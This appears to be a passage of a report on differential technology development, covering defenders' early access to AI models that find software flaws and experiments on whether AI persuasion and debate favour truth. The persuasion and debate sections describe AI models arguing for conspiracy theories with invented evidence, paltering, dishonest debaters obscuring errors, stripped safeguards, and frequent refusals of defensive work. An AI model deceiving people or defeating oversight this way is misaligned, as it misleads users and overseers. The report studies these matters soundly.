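In the model of the protection gap, delaying a danger by four months does as much good as bringing its protection forward by four. Forethought still prefers speeding up protection, for two reasons. Hardly anyone objects to a better virus detector, whereas people working on a technology will usually resist attempts to delay it. A breakthrough also takes only one successful team, while a delay requires every developer to hold back. For example, if the leading company pauses for six months but a rival two months behind keeps going, the danger arrives only two months later.

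Being able to act without consensus is a real advantage, but Forethought overstates it when it says that people can just go and build what they think is important. At least two governments have to accept a treaty inspector, even if a single team can invent it. People who have misjudged which tools are protective are also free to act without consensus.

Slowing down also has benefits that speeding up doesn't. In the example with the trials, almost all of the gap comes from the 12 months of testing on people. Even if AI did the protection's computer work instantly, the gap would shrink by only 1.2 months. The other ways to close it are to run the trials faster or to delay the danger. Delay also gives people time to prepare for dangers nobody has identified, for which a donor can't yet choose a protection to fund. But it makes useful technologies arrive later too.

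MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to slow the fastest period of AI progress. One is to require safety tests before release. Another is for a leading country to use its lead to slow down. They think it could keep that lead by credibly promising to share the benefits with its rivals.

More surprisingly, they suggest starting the period of rapid progress sooner. Improving algorithms now would leave less room for sudden improvement later, when AI is doing the research, so the change might be spread over more time. In the gap model, this looks like deliberately causing spillover. It could still help if institutions cope much better with gradual change, but it is easier to predict that the danger would come earlier than that progress would peak at a slower rate, so this seems a poor bet for a donor.

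Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's 30% is a judgement, given without a calculation. They argue that the field has neglected this work, and that many people can contribute without competing for the attention of a few politicians. Those arguments support moving some people into the work. But if AI will soon build most software cheaply, many of those people should collect data, arrange trials or persuade institutions to use what already exists.

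Some of this work also makes a slowdown more practical. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A company or country that slows down needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same, so a donor who funds reliable verification can help with both strategies.

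## Giving defenders first access to AI that finds software flaws

Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than others, rather than changing the order in which inventions arrive. AI companies have tried this in software security because their newest models are very good at finding the flaws that let someone break into a computer.

Some tools favour defenders because of how they work. A program that installs security updates automatically makes a computer harder to break into, whoever owns it. Criminals who use it protect their own machines but gain no new way into anyone else's. A tool that finds flaws can help either side, so it favours defenders only while they have it and attackers don't.

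The head start ends when attackers get the same tool, but the flaws defenders have repaired by then stay repaired. Its value therefore depends on how much they repair in that time.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A defender who suspects a flaw first has to check that it is real and serious, then report it to whoever maintains the program. The maintainers write a fix, make sure it doesn't break anything else, and publish it. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the fix, and until they do, their computers remain vulnerable.

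Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw and checking that it is real, usually by showing that an attack works, so skill at building attacks is useful to defenders too. After that, an attacker only needs to find a computer without the fix, while a defender may have to wait for a volunteer to read the report and then make sure the fix doesn't break something else, such as an accounting system.

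Publishing a fix risks revealing the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. People who find a flaw therefore wait, by convention, about 45 days after a fix is available before publishing the details, or 90 days after the discovery if there is no fix.

Suppose that every 30 days, half of the computers that still lack a fix install it. If attackers need 60 days to turn the published fix into a working attack, 25% of the computers are still exposed when the attack is ready. If AI cuts that to 5 days, 89% are exposed. Writing the fix faster wouldn't change either figure. To get back to 25%, users would have to install fixes twelve times as fast.

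Slow repairs also worsen the defender's odds in the earlier flaw-finding model. If each side finds 90% of ten flaws but the defender patches in time only half of those it finds, the attacker's chance of knowing about at least one unpatched flaw rises from 61% to 99.9%.

### When publishing helps defence

Security researchers have long argued about whether to publish the flaws they find. The argument spread to AI in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics used arguments from the same field. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. A team at the University of Washington built a fake-news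 generator called Grover, reasoning that people need to study such generators to defend against them.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that this reasoning applies better to software flaws than to AI. Publishing a discovery helps attackers only if they can use it and wouldn't have had it anyway. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the discovery but not to make it.

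Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers. A hundred could make a discovery themselves, 200 could use it after reading a scientific paper, and 700 couldn't follow the paper. Publishing the paper equips 200 more attackers. If 600 of the 700 could use a finished tool, publishing the tool as well equips 800, four times as many as the paper alone.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish to ask what decision they would like the whole field to adopt. They reject the excuse researchers sometimes give, that someone else will publish soon, because everyone in a field could give it at once.

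A publication helps defenders if it tells them something new and prompts people to work on a solution, and if a solution exists and is easy to distribute. Software usually meets these conditions. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and distribute the fix over the internet, and attackers might well have found the flaw without help.

Finding a flaw helps defenders less with locks than with software. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Nuclear engineering knowledge helps defenders even less, since knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

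Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be hard to fix because it often exploits social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be removed with a software update.

Software that detects AI-generated content is a limited defense because attackers can run their output through a detector and keep whatever passes. When Grover's developers tried this, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Checking phone calls for fake voices might also require listening to everyone's calls.

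Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. They considered only security, and they acknowledge that open research has other benefits.

An AI model that finds software flaws fits neither category well. It threatens software, which people can patch. But releasing the model doesn't tell defenders what to repair, as announcing a flaw does. They have to run it themselves and hope they search in the right places. Shevlane and Dafoe's favourable view of software also depended on programmers keeping up with reported flaws, which became much harder in 2026.

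### Whom to trust with a dangerous model

*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a way to choose who gets access to AI models that find software flaws. It criticizes AI companies for usually asking whether people could misuse a capability, but not which defenders could safely use it. If companies refuse everyone, attackers may still steal a model, build their own or use a freely available one, and defenders will be unprepared. The report calls this an "offensive overhang" and recommends giving some defenders access to even the most dangerous models.

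It describes three approaches, which a company can blend:

| | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promote access** | Lower-risk, such as those already common in free models | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers benefit too |
| **Manage access** | Medium-risk | Vetted defenders, with more freedom for the most trusted | Vetting is slow and complicated |
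| **Deny by default** | Highest-risk, such as those that give a small gang the abilities of a state | A few defenders under close supervision | Most defenders go without |

IAPS suggests judging the risk on a scale from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's highest score counts, so a model that scores 2 at spotting intruders and 5 at breaking in should be handled as a 5.

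Which defenders get access first depends on how securely they could use the model and how much others depend on them. The report gives priority to defenders whose work protects many others, because a software supplier's fix can reach all its customers. In one example, the makers of major operating systems get a model with almost no restrictions. Smaller security firms can ask it to prove that a flaw is exploitable, but not to plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets the ordinary version.

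### How capable the models have become

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking ability of AI models partly with a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

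Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of success, the newer one would still have at least three more successes than the earlier one about one time in eight. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that the earlier one failed to finish, so it probably is better.

AISI concludes from these results only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it has a way in. A great many real organisations probably have systems like this. The results don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company, because nobody defends the simulated network, the model starts with access to it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

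The same skill has helped defenders. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as they had found in an earlier version with an older model. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used AI to look for mistakes in the set-up of their research platform.

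Some people think Anthropic has exaggerated. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the restricted release "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. The research organisation Epoch AI reports another sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and its launch didn't cause a catastrophe.

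AISI's results partly support the sceptics, since GPT-5.5 did as well on The Last Ones as the first version of Mythos Preview. They also suggest that when one company holds back a model, defenders gain little time if a rival has a similar one almost immediately. The lack of noticeable harm after GPT-5.5's launch is weaker evidence that such models are harmless, because OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped some attackers and others may not have learned to use the model yet.

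### How Mythos Preview and Astra reached defenders

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it didn't plan to release its Mythos Preview model to the public. It instead offered the model through *Project Glasswing* (2026) to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

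In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. On 6 October, Anthropic opened a wider scheme with three tiers of access. Its *Cyber Verification Program* page says customers on any paid plan can apply, but they need approval.

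OpenAI gave more people access from the start. By April 2026 it was expanding its trusted-access scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with some filters removed, for work such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, including testing whether an attack would succeed.

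The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, answered 1.5% of them. With Blue access it answered 2%, and the specialised model in the Red tier answered 95%. Users have to prove their identity, accept monitoring and promise in writing to do only authorised work. From September, individual users also had to log in with a physical security key, which makes accounts harder to steal.

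OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, faced tighter limits. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified it as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. By OpenAI's definition, this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that full access would go to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access later for advanced defensive work through Daybreak Blue.

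Everyone else gets a version that is supposed to refuse dangerous requests. In tests where people tried to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one answer. Monitoring therefore matters as much as refusal, because it lets the company close an account before someone has made that many requests.

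The more organisations a programme approves, the more likely an attacker is to get access through one of them, even with careful vetting. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of employing an attacker or losing its login to one. With 200 organisations, there is a 2% chance of at least one leak. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will probably need the most advanced tools. With 200,000 organisations, it should expect about 20 leaks. A programme that reaches most defenders will almost certainly reach some attackers, so it needs ways to detect misuse and stop it.

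### Found, fixed and exploited

Anthropic's figures show how far fixing lags behind finding. Besides the partners' work, the company used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In its update of 22 May 2026, Anthropic gave these numbers for flaws of high or critical severity:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
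| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
| The flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received a report, in some cases without a prior check by people | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

Most of the flaws the model found were real, but maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious ones reported to them. Schneier finds it odd that people have patched so few, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust.

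Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Many reports were recent, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers are also overloaded, partly because other people send them worthless AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The company says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out unpatched flaws, so the true delay is probably longer.

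Firms can patch their own code much faster than open-source projects can, because firms can assign staff to the work, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

OpenAI tries to reduce the work for volunteers by sending fixes along with its reports. With the security firm Trail of Bits and others, it has examined 65 open-source projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 possible flaws, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers accepted, or about 24 accepted patches per 100 possible flaws. This rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 14%, because OpenAI's total isn't limited to serious flaws and its project may have had longer to collect results.

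Neither company says how many of these flaws attackers exploited before users installed a fix. Early access has led to repairs, but without that number nobody can tell whether it has prevented many break-ins. Attackers might never have found some of the flaws, which had gone unnoticed for decades, but they might have exploited others within weeks, with disastrous results.

### A head start of a few months

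Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The company that releases it can't monitor how people use it or take it back, and users can remove its safeguards. When an open-weight model matches a restricted one, attackers have the same capability as the defenders chosen for first access.

AISI estimated in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from February. On simulated networks it only matched a closed model from November 2025, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

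Open models also cost less to run. A long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the older closed models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, though it didn't get as far.

A few months is a short time for the repairs needed. Anthropic estimated that its scan of open-source software had found nearly 3,900 flaws that would prove both real and serious. Maintainers would have to fix about 130 a week to patch them all in seven months, or more than 220 a week to do it in four. They had fixed 75 in total by late May, and users would still need time to install the fixes.

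Organisations that join late get a shorter head start. One that received Mythos Preview in June, two months after the launch partners, lost half of the head start if it was four months long, or more than a quarter if it was seven.

The head start could also end before open models catch up if someone steals the restricted model, a rival company releases a similar one with weak safeguards, or a government builds its own. Or it could last longer than AISI's estimate, which AISI warns doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

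A later test suggests that the jump was hard to copy. The Decoder reported that British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. They found it the best open model yet at offensive cyber tasks, but far behind the leading American models. The result doesn't show how many months behind it was, because the American models had improved as well. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

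### The case against restricting access

One objection is that restricted access leaves out the organisations that most need help. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restricting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. A Lawfare article that shares some authors with *Asymmetry by Design* similarly said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into better protection where the need is greatest.

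Supporters of restriction can reply that a small hospital doesn't write its own software, so it benefits when its supplier repairs a flaw, even if the hospital never sees the model. This is a good argument for giving suppliers access first. But the hospital still has to install the repair, and its one technician may be busy. Early access for suppliers could even hurt the hospital for a while, because each published fix shows attackers where to look. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations say they expect attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them in the near term.

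The companies have responded with subsidies. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in Daybreak access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Anthropic has a $35 million fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). But credits pay only for the model, and someone still has to act on what it finds. If a town finds 50 flaws and each takes a technician two days to deal with, it needs 100 days of work that it may not be able to afford.

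*Asymmetry by Design* suggests a more promising approach for places like this, in which a government keeps a very capable model to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences. The town would get a list of its weaknesses without having to vet staff or protect a dangerous tool, though it would still need help with the repairs.

A second objection is that AI companies choose who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm that gets a powerful model months before its competitors may win their customers, whether or not it is the best defender. OpenAI also regards sales of defensive tools as an important source of revenue. It declined to name Astra's first testers, so outsiders can't check whether it chose them for their importance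 or their spending.

Someone has to choose who gets access, and the company that built the model knows what it can do. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues for a bigger government role, partly because intelligence agencies know about threats that companies can't see. An article in War on the Rocks calls on the US administration to decide who gets full-strength tools and to require that their use be logged and open to audit.

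Governments aren't neutral either, since many collect software flaws for spying. A government that controlled access could give its own hackers a head start and describe this as defence. Published criteria and a way to appeal would help no matter who decides on access, and would take little effort. They fit the earlier advice to limit what people can do with power as well as to choose those people carefully.

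The strongest objection is that open models help defenders too. Defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own computers, so they don't have to show their code to another company, and nobody can withdraw the model. Closed models are less dependable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into frequent refusals. Governments can also cut off access, as the US did in 2026 with an export control directive to suspend all use of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

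These are real benefits, but an open release also helps people who want to break in, and nobody can reverse it. Delaying the release is better if defenders will use the time to fix flaws, because the open model will then have fewer to find. If 1,000 flaws are waiting and defenders fix 100 a month, attackers who get the model after a five-month delay will find 500 left. If defenders fix only 10 a month, 950 will be left, and the delay will mostly have kept small defenders from helping.

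Restricting access to a model also serves no purpose once equally good open models exist. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that a company may then do better to give its own model to as many defenders as it can, since attackers can already download an open one.

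## Does argument by AI favour the truth?

Scott Alexander's case for debate assumes that being right helps people win arguments. He supported this with examples, but AI makes it possible to test the assumption. A researcher can tell one model to argue for an answer with some people and against it with others, thousands of times, and see which side shifts people's beliefs more.

In a fair test, the same arguer takes both sides, because otherwise the result might only show which side had the better speaker. The researchers also have to know which side is right, which rules out most political questions.

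What people already believe also matters. If 90% of them know the right answer, a truthful argument can win over at most the remaining 10%, while a lie could mislead up to 90%. The lie could therefore change more minds even if it is less persuasive.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In the best-known early experiment, from 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans tell a version of GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model then tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This was encouraging, because many people had assumed that evidence couldn't change believers' minds. But the model never argued for the theories, so the experiment didn't show whether being right had made it more persuasive.

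In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can both increase and reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue, which left room for their confidence to rise or fall. A model then argued either for or against the theory. Fact-checking software classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

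The first experiment used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and allowed it to invent evidence. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o with the same permission, and the figures were 11.9 and 12.9. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant in either experiment. When the experiments are combined in the standard way, arguing for falsehood moved belief by about a third of a point more than arguing against it, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

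So being right gave the model little or no help on average. But Alexander's argument needs only a small advantage for the truth, and a one-point advantage would fit within that margin.

The averages also don't show that large shifts in belief more often favoured the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

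But people thought the model argued better, gave them more new information and was more collaborative when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against those theories was challenging their judgement. Someone who picks an AI adviser by how helpful it seems could easily pick a misleading one.

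### What an honesty rule changes

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against the theories remained almost as persuasive, but its arguments for them lost almost two-thirds of their effect.

| Model | Points gained arguing for the theory | Points gained arguing against it | How many times as effective against |
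|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 0.9 |

Under the honesty rule, in about 15% of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and it often ended up arguing against the theory while presenting accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief in the theory by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as it had been without the rule.

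The remaining effect came largely from "paltering", or misleading people with true statements. For example, a model could accurately describe secret medical experiments by governments and let the listener conclude that aircraft are spraying mind-altering chemicals. A fact-checker who judges each claim separately will miss this. Even in the quarter of ordinary GPT-4o conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 11.5 points.

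The last three models in the table come from the fourth experiment, which again let models invent evidence. On average, they raised belief in the theories by 20.1 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 20.3 points when arguing against them. When the researchers told a fourth model, GPT-5.2, to promote a theory, it argued against the theory 62.5% of the time and refused another 15.6% of the time, so belief fell by 14 points.

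The earlier model of a donor choosing between a flexible tool for her own side and a truth-favouring tool for everyone applies to these ratios. An AI model that is 2.4 times as useful to the side that is right is the better choice unless she is more than 71% sure that her side is right. An AI model with a ratio of about 1 is a symmetric tool.

However, the honesty rule favours the truth only while it is in force. The first experiment used a model whose safeguards had been trained away, and users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models too. So the advantage depends on the model and its instructions and is not a general property of AI argument.

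### A quiz with known answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on more ordinary questions than conspiracy theories. They paid 888 people for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasting. Some people worked alone, while others chatted with a paid human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuaders argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong answer on the rest, and quiz takers knew only that the advice might not be helpful.

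People working alone got 70% of the questions right. With Claude arguing for the right answer, they got 82%, and with Claude arguing for the wrong one, 55%. Deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by 15 points and honest ones raised it by only 12, but accuracy had more room to fall than to rise because people working alone already got most of the questions right.

Comparing odds allows for this. People working alone gave about 2.4 right answers for every wrong one. Honest arguments from Claude roughly doubled that to 4.7, and deceptive ones roughly halved it to 1.2. The paid human persuaders had smaller effects, also about equal in both directions. Their honest arguments multiplied the odds by 1.5, and their deceptive ones divided them by 1.4. This is a rough calculation from averages, but like the conspiracy experiments, it suggests that being right helps a persuader little in a single conversation.

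Over several questions, Claude's arguments came to favour the truth somewhat more. Its success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success rate for right answers showed no clear decline. When people stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they afterwards followed its advice 60% of the time, down from 73%.

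Liu and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs replicating. It suggests that people can learn to distrust an unreliable AI if they know enough to recognise some of its false claims. This is much harder on questions about existential risk, where it may take decades to find out who was right. Distrust is also an imperfect defence, because people who stop listening to a dishonest adviser will ignore it even when it is right.

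### Winning by saying more

People running a political campaign don't have to give an AI equal practice on both sides, and would rather make it as persuasive as possible. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects accuracy. Its 76,977 British participants talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. These issues have no agreed right answer, so the experiments can't show whether being right makes an AI more persuasive. But the researchers could use software to check the models' factual claims, and checked 466,769 of them.

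Giving people a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling stories did less well, and appealing to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

But the AI's claims were often inaccurate, so this result is less favourable to the truth than it looks. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the fact-heavy strategy, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. In another experiment, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way made open models more persuasive but slightly less accurate.

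In the most persuasive set-ups, a model made about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the average set-up, it made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Listeners in the most persuasive set-ups therefore heard about three times as many true claims (15.5 instead of 4.7) but about seven times as many false ones (6.6 instead of 0.9).

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, though this is weak evidence because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The errors look more like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. If so, developers might be able to remove many of them without making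 their models much less persuasive, but they have little commercial reason to try unless customers can tell the difference.

Customers mostly can't tell when an AI is making false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly listeners felt it had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

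The 2026 experiments were designed mainly to compare AI with skilled people. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 12.9 for AI. AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus, and compared with those who had an unrelated chat, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser.

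AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. It then made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its methods. A speed limit could therefore stop AI from overwhelming human speakers with claims, but it might not help the truth, because a liar limited to 12 claims can still choose the most persuasive ones. Slower messages do give listeners more time to think of objections, but the experiment didn't compare true positions with false ones.

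The effects of a single conversation mostly faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared. But people may talk to the same AI every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of many conversations add up.

If millions of people rely on a few AI models, they will also share those models' mistakes. In the earlier voting models, a small advantage for the truth doesn't grow when everyone relies on the same misleading source. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if both sides of a dispute can use the best AI models, the companies that supply them could influence the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

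### Letting the other side reply

In most of these experiments, each person heard only one side. Alexander recommended debate, in which an opponent can answer, so the experiments may have left out the part that favours the truth.

The conspiracy experiments included a partial test. After a model had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told people that it might have lied to them, and a new model rebutted the first model's false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19 points and ended up almost 6 points lower than before the first conversation. This shows that people can recover from being misled, but the conditions were unusually good. The correction came immediately, with a warning, and the second model was given the whole conversation and the first model's instructions. Voters who have chatted with a propaganda bot will rarely get any of this help.

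Speaking in public also seems to favour the truth. In the fourth experiment, people wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When the model had argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the model had argued for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model. People may be more careful about what they say when their reputation is at stake, though nobody in the experiment published anything.

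Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a fuller version of debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models defend opposite answers, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Irving et al. hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one.

Suppose an honest model and a lying one disagree about the total of a ledger of 1,024 pages, and the judge has time to check only one page. The judge asks the liar for the total of each half. The liar's overall total is wrong, so at least one of the halves must be wrong too, or they won't add up to it. The honest model points to a wrong half, and the judge asks the liar to split that one. After ten rounds only one page is left, and the judge can check it, so the honest model wins even though the judge didn't have time to add up the whole ledger.

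In their first, much simpler experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them.

Early results with written arguments were less encouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues published *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Khan and colleagues got better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where models debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Compared with judging without help, debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for weaker models acting as judges.

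The rules probably explain part of this result. The debaters could quote from the story, and software showed the judge which quotations were genuine, so the judge had a few facts that neither side could fake.

Debate seems to help less when the judge already has all the information and the hard part is the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on tasks including mathematics and programming. It worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and results on other tasks were mixed.

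In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge factual claims about Covid and climate change, subjects on which many people hold strong opinions. Those who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were about 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than those who heard only one adviser. People who began with sceptical views also improved, but less than those with mainstream views.

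Debate has a deeper weakness when even the honest model can't locate the error. In the ledger example, it could add up each half to see which was wrong. But a dishonest model might split a false claim into a hundred plausible steps, with a mistake in one of them that neither model can identify. The honest model can then only object that there must be an error somewhere, and it would have to make the same objection to a sound argument it couldn't follow.

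Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, in which one model breaks the problem into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. They proved that an honest model can win under these rules, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Real arguments may not meet this condition.

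A right of reply looks more promising than relying on listeners to notice lies. It works best when the judge can check the decisive point, so it should come with verified quotations, records or calculations where possible.

### Helping people see or making them agree

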